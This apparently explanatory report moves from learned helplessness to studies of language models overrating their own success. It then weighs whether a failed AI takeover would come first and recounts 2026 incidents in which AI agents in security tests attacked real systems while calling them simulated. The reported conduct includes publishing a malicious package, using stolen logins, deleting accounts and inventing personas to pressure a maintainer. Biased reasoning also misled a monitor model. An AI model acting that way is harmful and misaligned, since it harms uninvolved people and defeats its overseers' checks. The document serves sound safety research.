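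The first two groups had received identical shocks, so only the difference in control could explain the result. Maier and Seligman's laboratory studied about 150 dogs after inescapable shocks, and two thirds of them failed to learn to escape later shocks, compared with about 5% of dogs that had received no such shocks. The helpless dogs were able to jump, since a dog that had sat through repeated shocks would often jump across when someone opened a door on the far side at the end of a session.

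Maier and Seligman originally proposed that the dogs had learned that $\Delta P$ was zero. This was true of the first shocks, which nothing the dogs did affected, but they went on expecting it in a box where it was false. A dog that does not try to escape gets no evidence that it can. Maier and Seligman add that even an animal that responds and gets relief often has difficulty learning that the response worked. The agents in the lever examples did not have this problem, because one pull of a good lever convinced them.

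Hiroto and Seligman (1975) found similar effects in people after inescapable noise or unsolvable problems. Maier and Seligman illustrate the effect with two students solving anagrams that all have their letters scrambled in the same order. One student notices the order after four anagrams, while the other, who has just faced unsolvable problems, needs seventeen.

Some of the evidence fit the original explanation poorly. The dogs' helplessness wore off in two or three days, which is surprisingly fast for something they had learned. In 2016 Maier and Seligman reversed their theory. They now hold that passivity is an unlearned reaction to prolonged shock, and that animals do not react this way if they learn that they have control.

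*From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) draws most of its evidence from male rats that could stop shocks to their tails by turning a wheel. The shocks excite the dorsal raphe nucleus, a cluster of brainstem cells that releases serotonin, and this makes rats passive later. When a rat has control, its prefrontal cortex detects this and inhibits those cells. When researchers silenced the prefrontal cortex, rats with control still learned to turn the wheel but were later as bad at escaping as rats that had had no control. When researchers instead activated the prefrontal cortex of rats without control, those rats later escaped well.

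Female rats learned to turn the wheel as quickly as males, but having control did not protect them. They relied on a habit-forming brain system that links a situation to an act without tracking whether the act has any effect. Blocking one type of dopamine receptor shifted them to the system that does track this, and then control protected them too. An animal can therefore exercise control competently without its brain registering that it has any.

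*Is Learned Helplessness Learned* argues that there is not yet enough evidence against the old theory, and *Neural signaling mechanisms in depression*, a review from March 2026, still presents it. The experiments on rats are strong evidence that detecting control protects them, but they do not rule out that animals also learn that they lack it. If the new theory is right, a passive animal may have no belief about whether it can escape, so its failure to try is poor evidence that it underestimates its power. Experiments that ask people to rate their control numerically avoid this problem.

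Baratta and colleagues also found that an early experience of control has lasting effects. Rats that had stopped shocks with a wheel when they were 35 days old coped better with inescapable shocks 56 days later. In such rats, the prefrontal cortex responds to inescapable shocks much as it does to escapable ones. This mistake about control protects them. A similar mistake can help people with panic disorder, who can become intensely anxious when they breathe air rich in carbon dioxide. Clark and Wohl describe an experiment in which such patients panicked less if they had a dial that they believed would reduce the gas, even though the dial did nothing. Some slot machines have a button for stopping the reels that also has no effect on the result, which the machine settles when the reels start to spin. In this case, the false sense of control can keep people playing and losing money.

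## How well language models predict their own success

In the button experiments, psychologists could compare people's estimates of their control with the true figure. Researchers can test a language model in a similar way. They give it a task, ask for the probability that it will succeed, and then have it try.

A model's predictions can be wrong in two ways. It can show *overconfidence*, the amount by which its predicted success rate exceeds its actual success rate. It can also be poor at *discrimination*, which means telling tasks it will succeed at from tasks it will fail at, whatever its average confidence.

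| Task | Predicted chance of success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | Success |
| B | 0.8 | Failure |
| C | 0.7 | Success |
| D | 0.6 | Failure |

The average prediction is 0.75 and the model succeeds half the time, so its overconfidence is 0.25. A score called the AUROC measures discrimination as the share of pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher prediction. Three of the four pairs meet this condition (all except C and B), so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives 0.5 on average.

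Subtracting 0.25 from every prediction would remove the overconfidence but leave the discrimination at 0.75. A model that answered 0.5 for every task would have no overconfidence and no discrimination.

### Coding tasks and contracts

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, ran three experiments on Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models. In the first, each model read 1,140 short programming tasks and predicted whether it would solve each one in a single attempt. It tried to solve the tasks separately. Barkan and colleagues turned off private reasoning in the models that had it, because those models could otherwise have solved a task before predicting the result.

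Every model was overconfident. Most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would complete and which they would fail, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this. The Claude family was an exception, since its more capable models were less overconfident and seemed better at telling the tasks apart. But most Claude models were still worse at this than several Llama and GPT models.

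In the second experiment, each model received 512 sequences of nine contracts. A contract paid a dollar if the model solved a task and cost it a dollar if it tried and failed, while declining was free. After each contract it accepted, the model received feedback on whether it had succeeded. Barkan and colleagues drew on 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, with one sequence for each of the 2⁹ = 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks. A model that accepted every contract would make nothing on average, and one that predicted its success perfectly would make 50 cents per contract.

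By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts it was offered, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its predictions or its choices, and its profit stayed near zero. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn much more, but the larger Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. All the models kept predicting success more than half the time, although they could complete only half the contracts.

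The models that earned more did so mainly by accepting fewer contracts, since their discrimination improved only slightly. Suppose a model predicts a 0.9 chance of success on every task it can solve and 0.7 on every task it cannot. Its discrimination is perfect, but if it accepts every task it rates above 0.5, it will accept them all and earn nothing. If it raises its threshold to 0.8, it will earn the full 50 cents with the same predictions.

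Given their predictions, the models chose fairly rationally. Each kept closely to a threshold, accepting contracts above it and declining those below. Barkan and colleagues used these thresholds to work out how much each model valued money. If $u(w)$ is the utility of having made $w$ dollars so far, an agent at its threshold $t$ is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

$$t\,u(w+1) + (1-t)\,u(w-1) = u(w).$$

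An agent that does not mind risk has a threshold of 0.5. An agent with a threshold of 0.8 considers losing a dollar four times as bad as gaining one is good. All the models were averse to risk, and their choices were close to those of an agent maximizing expected utility. They chose badly because their predictions were too high, like the agent in the earlier example that put its chance of doing A at 0.95 when it was 0.05.

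However, a model may have a high threshold because it has learned not to trust its own predictions, rather than because it is averse to risk. If its predictions are 0.3 too high, for example, it would accept only contracts above 0.8. Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated confidence may differ from the confidence that guides its choices. Sonnet 3.5's acceptance rate fell much further than its predictions did, so it may have learned more about its own limits than those predictions showed.

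In the third experiment, ten models worked on 500 software problems, with up to 70 tool calls (single steps, such as running a command) for each. After every step, the model predicted whether it would eventually succeed. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. Barkan and colleagues had expected the predictions to improve as the models got to know each problem.

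The Sonnet models quickly grew confident on problems they went on to solve, so at first they got better at distinguishing these from problems they would fail. But their confidence also gradually rose on the problems they would fail, and their ability to distinguish the two groups fell below its starting level. Most of the OpenAI models got better at making this distinction. Models that reasoned at length before acting predicted their success no better than the others.

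### Asking the model to look for faults

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 100 harder software problems. One copy of a model tried to repair the software, and another copy estimated the chance that the repair would work. The second copy could read the project's files but not run its tests. It made its estimate before the repair began, at three points during it, or after reading the finished repair.

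| Model | Actual success | Predicted after reading the repair | Discrimination before the work | Discrimination after reading the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Reading the finished repair seems to have made discrimination slightly worse. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they go the same way for all three models. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair raises the judge's confidence. In one case, the judge estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand, because the repair depended on an exact web browser setting that would be hard to know without looking it up. After reading a tidy repair, it raised the estimate to 82%, but the repair failed.

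Confidence fell as the work went on. Claude Opus 4.5's dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its actual success rate. The drop was slightly larger on problems it solved than on those it failed, so it didn't help predict which ones the model would solve. Barkan and colleagues had found that the Sonnet models grew more confident as they worked. The results may differ because Barkan and colleagues asked the model doing the work, whereas Kaddour and colleagues asked a second copy and told it to consider signs of confusion.

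Kaddour and colleagues also prompted the judge to look for faults in the finished repair before giving its estimate. This reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. Across the three models, the share of failed repairs that received an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. One repair added a book identifier to the data a program fetched but not to the program's reply. The ordinary judge gave the repair an 85% chance of success, while the judge looking for faults identified the omission and gave it 25%.

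Looking for faults lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by 0.12 for failed repairs and 0.11 for successful ones, nearly the same effect as subtracting a constant from every estimate. Gemini lowered its estimates by 0.18 for failed repairs and 0.05 for successful ones, and Claude by 0.16 and 0.08. The larger drops for failed repairs suggest that these two models were finding real faults, although 100 problems are too few to rule out chance.

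### Models from the second half of 2026

Later models can do much more, but most still overrate their chances. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to predict their chances of success at tasks done by typing commands into a computer. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models anyone can download, was overconfident by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder set. Two much smaller models were overconfident by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

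The identical predictions are consistent with the idea that a model judges how hard a task is for AI in general rather than for itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports a similar pattern for behaviour, such as whether a model will give in when a user pushes back. When models saw the test questions and predicted their own behaviour, their predictions had a correlation of 0.24 with what they did. When they answered the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28. The most advanced models showed no clear advantage in knowing about themselves in particular.

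Language models still overestimate their success when they review finished work. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), models read the record of their own engineering work and forecast its score on hidden tests. Every model's average forecast was too high, by 13 points for Beam 1.0 and by 40 for Gemini 4 Argon. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents built models to forecast investment returns. When the agents thought their forecasting model would probably beat a simple historical average, Opus put the chance at 59% on average and Sol at 69%, but the actual success rates were 41% and 48%.

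The closest evidence on rare, very difficult attempts comes from mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model gave its chance of settling each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its predictions implied that it would settle about 54, but it settled 9. Answering 50% every time would have produced a lower average squared error, the usual measure of accuracy. Although the model greatly underestimated how hard the conjectures were, its predictions were useful for identifying the easier ones. Its discrimination was 0.71, higher than any score in the table above. It settled 3 of the 8 conjectures that it rated between 80% and 89%, but only 2 of the 42 that it rated between 50% and 59%.

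Training can partly improve an agent's ability to predict its own success. The agent in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) received rewards for stating a confidence that matched its eventual results. It learned to tell earlier which tasks it would fail, but it did not learn to tell which of several attempts at the same task would fail.

How overconfident a model is also depends on how hard the task is. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, gave 11 somewhat older models a range of tests. In one, the models guessed the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age the person had already reached, and estimated the chance that the guess was within a given margin. When the margin was one year, the models gave themselves a 34% chance on average, but the real chance was under 10%. With wider margins,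 they tended to be *under*confident. The simplest explanation is that difficulty affects success more than it affects confidence. People show the same pattern.

### Agents that expect to choose badly

An agent can also underrate itself because of how its designers built it. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) studies models that learn to continue records of other agents' behaviour. A designer can turn such a model into an agent by having it predict the next action in a record assumed to end in success, then carrying out that action.

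A three-round game illustrates the problem. In each round, the agent plays a diamond or a heart. The best plan is to play three diamonds, which always wins. If the agent starts with a heart, it wins half the time, whatever it plays afterwards. If it starts with a diamond but plays a heart later, it loses.

Suppose the model learned from players who chose at random. They chose three diamonds in one eighth of their games and won all of these. They began half their games with a heart and won half of those, which is another quarter of all games. Two thirds of the winning games therefore began with a heart, so the agent opens with a heart two thirds of the time.

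The agent avoids opening with a diamond because random players who do so usually spoil their chances later. The agent would not, since every winning record that begins with a diamond continues with two more. It chooses its first card as if a worse player were going to choose the others, so it wins two thirds of its games when it could win them all. AIXI makes the opposite mistake with the lever that damages its machine, because it assumes that it will choose well later.

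Douglas and colleagues call this error *predictor-policy incoherence*. The model is already right about the original players, so a larger model or more records of their games would not remove the error. The remedy is to retrain the model on its own games. In those games, an opening diamond always leads to a win and an opening heart does so half the time, so each round of training on the winning games doubles the odds of opening with a diamond, from 1:2 to 1:1, then 2:1, 4:1 and so on. Douglas and colleagues prove that in any finite game of this general kind, repeating the process leads to a best possible policy in the limit, provided the original players had some chance of making every move.

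One test of the idea used a Decision Transformer, a model that learns from sequences of moves labelled with their results. It was trained on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, then played to win against an opponent that moved at random. A win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5. When the model moved first, it averaged 0.71. After training on 10,000 of its own games it averaged 0.82, and after a second round 0.83. This fits the theory, but the extra training could have improved its play in other ways. The measured incoherence fell after the first round and rose again after the second. The theory allows this because it guarantees coherence only in the limit.

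Imitation can also make an agent overconfident. Suppose an expert trader uses private information to buy only before the price rises and sell only before it falls, so every recorded trade makes a profit. A model that learns from these records without the private information will buy or sell at random, but will expect a profit either way. Training the model on the results of its own trades would also correct this. Developers already train language models on the models' own output, so imitation probably doesn't fully explain their remaining overconfidence.

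Douglas and colleagues suggest that designers might deliberately keep errors like these in a powerful agent, so that it stays mistaken about what it can control. But the training that makes an agent more capable also removes these errors, so the designers would have to skip much of that training.

Some recent models underrate themselves, though not necessarily for this reason. In preliminary tests, *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked models to score their own attempts at rebuilding computer programs. GPT-5.6 Sol generally scored itself too high. Claude Opus 5 usually scored itself too low, often by more than 10 points, and gave 86% to two attempts that had earned 99.5% and 96.7%. Its average result was 96.8%, so it had little room to overrate itself. Both models overrated themselves on one program that they rebuilt very badly, each guessing about 70% when the true scores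 were 7% and 14.5%.

The models also underestimated their speed. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked three of them how long they would need for each of 222 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts were typically about three times the actual time, GPT-6 Astra's 1.4 times and Claude Fable 5.1's 1.3 times. People usually expect their own tasks to take less time than they do. A model can therefore overestimate both its chance of finishing a task and how long it will work on it.

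### Would a failed takeover come first?

These results bear on a dispute about whether people would see an AI system try to take over the world and fail before another one succeeded. Some writers on AI risk think this unlikely. They expect that few systems would be capable enough to do frightening damage but too weak to win, and that such a system would realise it was too weak and wait until it was stronger.

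Others reply that the first system to act will be the one that most overrates its chances. Suppose a thousand hostile systems each estimate how many years of preparation they need. The right answer is 10, and their estimates are correct on average, with a standard deviation of 2 years. The lowest estimate will typically be about 3.5 years, so the first attack comes far too early. With ten systems the lowest estimate is about 6.9 years, and with three it is 8.3. Waiting is also risky, because people might discover or replace the system, or a rival might act first.

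The claim that a weak system would know its weakness fits the evidence poorly. Suppose success is worth 1 to the system, failure 0 and waiting $v$. It attacks if it thinks its chance of success is greater than $v$. If the real chance is 0.1 but it believes 0.6, it will attack whenever $v$ is between 0.1 and 0.6, even though waiting is worth more to it. A high threshold may not prevent this. The model that attempted the 87 conjectures gave nine of them a chance of 80% or more, and failed on six of those.

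An agent may also recognize that it cannot succeed and still not stop. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on GPT-5.5 a set of 64 tasks that could not be done as requested, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 54 tasks, but it gave up properly and for the right reason, without inventing a result, in only 26 of those.

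Some evidence suggests that models can be cautious, however. The models that Barkan and colleagues tested turned down contracts that looked profitable by their own predictions, and several became more selective after failing. A system that had failed at smaller schemes might likewise become less confident about a larger one. But we cannot count on this, because GPT-4.1 learned almost nothing from its losses.

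Another weakness in the case for an early attack is that the calculation with a thousand systems assumes their errors are independent, and the errors of real models are not. Before the work began, Kaddour and colleagues' three models agreed about whether a repair would succeed for 87% of the problems, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. If half the variance in the thousand estimates came from a shared error, the earliest estimate would typically be about 5.4 years instead of 3.5. But a shared error towards optimism would make every system move too soon. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's results suggest the opposite error, and systems that overestimate how long they need would tend to wait too long.

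Even if today's models are overconfident about code, this is weak evidence about how well a model would judge its own plan to seize power. A model can learn what coding tasks are like from many examples with known results, but there are no such examples of AI takeovers. People defending themselves would also try to deceive or outwit the model, which doesn't happen when tests check a code repair. How a model behaves with a dollar at stake in an experiment may reveal little about how it would behave if failure meant permanent shutdown. And a system planning an attack would have a reason to lie about its confidence.

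Rare successes are also hard to measure. If 300 independent attempts all failed, the real chance of success could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Nobody could make 300 attempts at a takeover under the same conditions. Discrimination helps little with a single takeover plan, because the system must decide whether the plan's chance of success is high enough, and it can rank plans correctly without knowing how likely any of them is to succeed.

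Coding experiments also measure only whether the model achieves the intended result. A model's forecast that a repair will pass its tests can be accurate even if the repair causes damage elsewhere that the model did not account for. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the model's estimate of how far its actions reach. An attempted takeover could fail and still do great harm. Konopinski and his colleagues gave a similar warning about a nuclear reaction that died out in the air.

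*Will there be warning shots?*, an If Anyone Builds It web page accompanying a book on the dangers of superintelligence, argues that visible failures would change little because a system clumsy enough to fail would not resemble the one people should fear. Developers could blame the disaster on the system's stupidity and offer a smarter one as the solution. The page also notes that governments did not ban the riskiest virus research after the COVID pandemic, even though experts had not ruled out a laboratory accident as the cause.

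The experiments on models' forecasts cannot test this view, because it concerns how people would respond. Some of the page's examples support it and others count against it. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, NASA's engineers traced the probable causes and later landed people on the Moon, and investigations of air crashes have made flying very safe. *If Anyone Builds It* explains the difference by saying that engineers understood their rockets and aircraft, whereas AI developers can only retrain a system until its bad behaviour becomes rare.

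Chen and colleagues found a small example of that problem when they used an automatic search to revise the instructions and software around their agent. In simulated customer service for a shop, the revisions raised the share of impossible requests that the agent handled correctly from 42% to 61% on the requests used in the search. On new requests, the share stayed at 25%. People who respond to a visible failure may also fix that failure without fixing its cause. Visible failures have already occurred. In 2026, AI systems attacked real computers while calling them simulated.

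## AI systems that attacked real computers while calling them simulated

In July 2026, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 security tests and found that three of its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model plays an attacker in a made-up scenario and has to find secret information, the flag, on another machine. Anthropic told each model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. The models were like the power company's operator who mistakes the real control room for the replica, except that the people in charge had told them they were in a simulation.

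Anthropic found a fourth case in August, then searched about 481 million more records and found no others as serious. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers all four cases, which involved seven test runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours each. None of the instructions specified which systems the model was allowed to attack.

### What the models took their targets to be

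Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. It planned to reach the flag by publishing a malicious package in the public registry from which most Python software is installed. It expected the fictional company's machines to install the package. Before publishing it, the model noted that on the real internet this would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet it could reach was fake, partly because it did not recognise the genuine authorities that vouched for the security of its connections, and partly because the machines correctly gave the year as 2026.

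The registry removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already run it. Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors in the exercise. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages, and the model used login details from that system to get into the company's database. It did not know the company existed when it published the package. The model could affect anyone who installed the package, though it believed it could affect only a fictional firm.

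An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, tested whether its surroundings were real. Its original target had shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model reached the public internet while looking for it. The genuine security certificates suggested that this internet was real, but a well-known public file store was missing and some replies came back implausibly fast, which suggested a simulation. The model decided that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet. It mistook neighbouring machines for other contestants' targets and broke into one. Hundreds of actions later, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

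Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. Its fictional target had nearly the same name as a real company, and in four runs it found the real company's website and attacked it. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it downloaded user records and deleted an account, and in its reasoning it described the site and its users as real. When researchers reran the attack and interrupted it with questions, the model answered 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had authorisation to attack. On average, it gave a 47% chance that the organisers had an arrangement with a real company, 27% that they had built the site for the exercise, and 25% that the company was not involved in the exercise.

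Opus 4.7 was therefore largely right about which systems it could affect, but it was wrong about whether it had permission. Even by its own figures, there was a one in four chance that it was attacking an uninvolved company.

The fourth case, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to quit. The quit command was listed among its available actions but did not work, and it tried seven more times during the run. It later broke into an outside organisation's machine. It never called its surroundings simulated, but it treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages, and raised the possibility that they were unrelated to it in only 1%.

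### Changing the evidence

In July, Anthropic judged these incidents to be closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (the match between what a model does and what its makers intend). The models had received false information, and their belief that they were in a simulation was arguably reasonable. Anthropic's judgment relied on the models' written reasoning to explain why they acted.

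For the September assessment, Anthropic tested that account by checking whether the model acted differently when its belief changed. The researchers cut off a transcript partway through, altered the evidence in it, and let the model continue. When a rerun lasted several steps, another model wrote the replies that would have come from the outside world.

The researchers reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package. When they added signs that the internet was real, the share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it acted outside the test environment about 45% of the time with or without those signs. The other two models responded more to the researchers' changes.

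| Model | Change to the transcript | Result without the change | Result with the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal model | An invented name replaces the real company's | Stops in 5.5% of reruns | Stops in 0% |
| Internal model | Its reasoning starts with a statement that the target is real | Stops in 5.5% | Stops in 100% |
| Opus 4.7 | A registration record shows an established business | Acts against the site in 69% | 67% |
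| Opus 4.7 | A notice from the site forbids access | Acts against the site in 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbids access | Acts against the site in 69% | 0% |

The results for Opus 4.7 fit what it said. It already thought the company was real, so more evidence of this made no difference, but evidence that it lacked permission did. Belief clearly mattered for the internal model, although the model stopped reliably only when the researchers put the conclusion into its reasoning. Putting a neutral sentence there raised the stopping rate to 14%, so a small part of the effect may come from the interruption itself.

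Mythos 5 did respond to one kind of evidence, an explicit statement that the machine it was contacting was live on the public internet. When the researchers added this line, the model never went on to publish the package by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so.

This pattern is easier to understand if one separates the model's belief from how much it cares about being wrong. Suppose that winning the flag in a simulation is worth 1 and attacking a real outsider costs $H$. If $r$ is the probability that the target is real, attacking is worthwhile only if

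$$1 - r > rH, \quad\text{or}\quad r < \frac{1}{1+H}.$$

An agent that considers the harm 99 times as important as the flag should stop once $r$ reaches 1%. An agent that continues when $r$ is 80% must consider the harm less than a quarter as important as the flag. Its belief changes what it does only when it is close to certain that the target is real. An agent can therefore act recklessly without being mistaken about its surroundings. Mythos 5 remarked that the target might be real, but that does not amount to a probability of 80%, so we cannot infer its threshold from its reruns.

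The researchers sometimes asked Mythos 5 for a probability, and it once gave a 5% chance that its target was real. At that probability, it should have stopped if the harm mattered more than 19 times as much as the flag. When asked why it was going ahead, it called the 5% "a lazy hedge" and lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less. In 56% of the cases where it had admitted some chance of real harm, this kind of question led it to go back to being certain that everything was simulated. It stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7% of them.

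### Reading the evidence in one direction

Another test showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence, one piece at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly read the evidence that way after only 1% of its actions, described what it saw as part of the simulation after 72%, and ignored the matter after 27%. The internal model showed a smaller gap. A fresh copy judged 66% of the evidence from its testing period to be signs of the real internet, compared with 31% in the original run.

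The fresh copies had less reason to think they were in a simulation, because they had not spent hours in an exercise whose organisers had said there was no internet access. But suppose this information makes an agent 99% sure that it is in a simulation, which is odds of 99 to 1. One piece of evidence that is twice as likely on the real internet lowers the odds to about 50 to 1, so the agent can still reasonably call its surroundings simulated. Seven such pieces, if independent, would lower the odds to about 0.8 to 1, and Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions in which it could have found such evidence. The pieces may not be independent, because a good enough replica of the internet would get all of them right, but nobody is likely to build a replica with working payment processors for a single exercise.

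The objection also does not explain how Mythos 5's answers changed over time. When researchers paused the transcript and asked whether its actions might affect real systems, it acknowledged that they might up to 88% of the time shortly after it committed to publishing the package. That figure fell to about 15% some 200 actions later and was near zero when it published. The model became more certain that it was in a simulation while it gathered more evidence that it was on the real internet. It also admitted possible harm more often when researchers described its answer as a private note that operators would not read (27% rather than 13%).

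Anthropic suspected that the model kept going partly because it had already started. To test this, the researchers inserted a reminder that it should deal only with systems named in its task. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next move, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three turns since the reminder.

The internal model was more willing to admit its bias. When asked after the period of testing, it always conceded at least some bias, and in 28% of its answers it reversed its conclusion and accepted that the internet was real. When researchers reran that period with only unambiguous evidence of reality, it attacked none of the real targets, but it always began looking for others that might be simulated. If its instructions said that it could abandon a broken exercise without penalty, it always did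 so within four turns of finding its target gone. The goal of finishing a task seems to have made the model more likely to adopt a convenient belief about its surroundings, and permission to stop removed much of the reason to adopt it.

Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity with a tool that describes in ordinary language what a model is representing at a given moment. Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated at 234 of its actions. At 44 of these (19%), the tool's description contained a signal that the surroundings were real, though the model had not written this. In 4% of 2,430 answers in which the model called its actions harmless, the tool repeatedly described it as rationalising. That may only reflect the text, because the model was writing an argument that would let it continue. The tool can also produce false descriptions. Anthropic regards this evidence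 as weak, and the reruns are much stronger evidence of bias.

### A change of verdict

By September, Anthropic had concluded that the incidents involved two faults in the models as well as the misconfiguration. It calls the first biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify what it is doing. The second is recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also acknowledged that it should not have relied only on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

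The July disclosure treated the internal model's decision to stop as a reason for cautious optimism. But in the reruns, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and a 94% chance within 500. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

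Some evidence still favours the milder verdict. People the models had reason to trust had given them false information, and telling Mythos 5 directly that the internet was real did stop it from using its original route. Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and none of the models tried to hide what it had done or pursued a goal beyond its exercise. The experiments make a strong case that Mythos 5's statements did not follow the evidence, but they do not settle whether it sincerely held a belief it had formed badly or was only saying what allowed it to continue.

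A strong expectation of being in a simulation may also have come from training. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulated. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that its surroundings weren't real, which was true. Elga's principle can make such an expectation reasonable, but the expectation doesn't justify an attack, because the right choice also depends on how bad the attack would be if the surroundings were real.

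Anthropic could not find a single cause for the bias. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one that had not practised on exercises designed to teach appropriate limits. In some of these exercises, a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model earns a reward only for accepting failure. A later test scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. The released model averaged about 4.1, and a version with more of this practice averaged about 2.8. Anthropic now thinks it was a mistake to leave the exercises out.

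Mythos 5's reasoning also misled a monitor, another AI model that checks transcripts for dangerous behaviour. When Anthropic tested the monitor on the record of the incident, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, it flagged about half.

Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which made the models, although the September verdict is less favourable to the company than the July one. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, wide access to transcripts and staff for an investigation, but METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes,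 2026), was based only on a general risk report and did not investigate these incidents.

### When nobody said there was no internet

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in the last week of July. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a security exercise 122 times with seven models and deliberately gave them internet access. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs included such actions.

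In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused. In August, UK AISI could not say to what extent the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) later found that the agent had called its targets "personas" and described them as simulated. In this case, the model could not have got the idea from a false statement that it had no internet access.

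Järviniemi and colleagues tested the belief by editing Mythos 5's summary of its own earlier work. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Then they either let the model continue in a simulated environment or asked it about the situation. When asked, it usually answered after about four additions that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. But when allowed to continue, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

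This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one clear line was enough to keep Mythos 5 from its original route. Where the information appeared may explain the difference. Anthropic put its line in the most recent output, whereas Järviniemi and colleagues put theirs in a summary and then let the model work for up to 50 turns. Anthropic's scope reminder also lost more than half its effect within three turns. If this explanation is right, an agent can have accurate information about its reach, report it when asked, and soon stop acting on it.

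Like Mythos 5, five other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, often continued the attack in situations where they answered that it would harm real people. This result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the question was simply whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5 and two other Claude models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. But a human programmer who used such an assistant would have the same file, and if the file is equally likely either way, it isn't evidence for either. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested. Carelessness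 alone would sometimes produce errors in the other direction too, so this one-sided pattern is good evidence of bias. The evidence might be slightly weaker than it looks, because the researchers knew that the maintainer was real and may have been less likely to notice bad arguments for that conclusion.

### Breaking out on purpose

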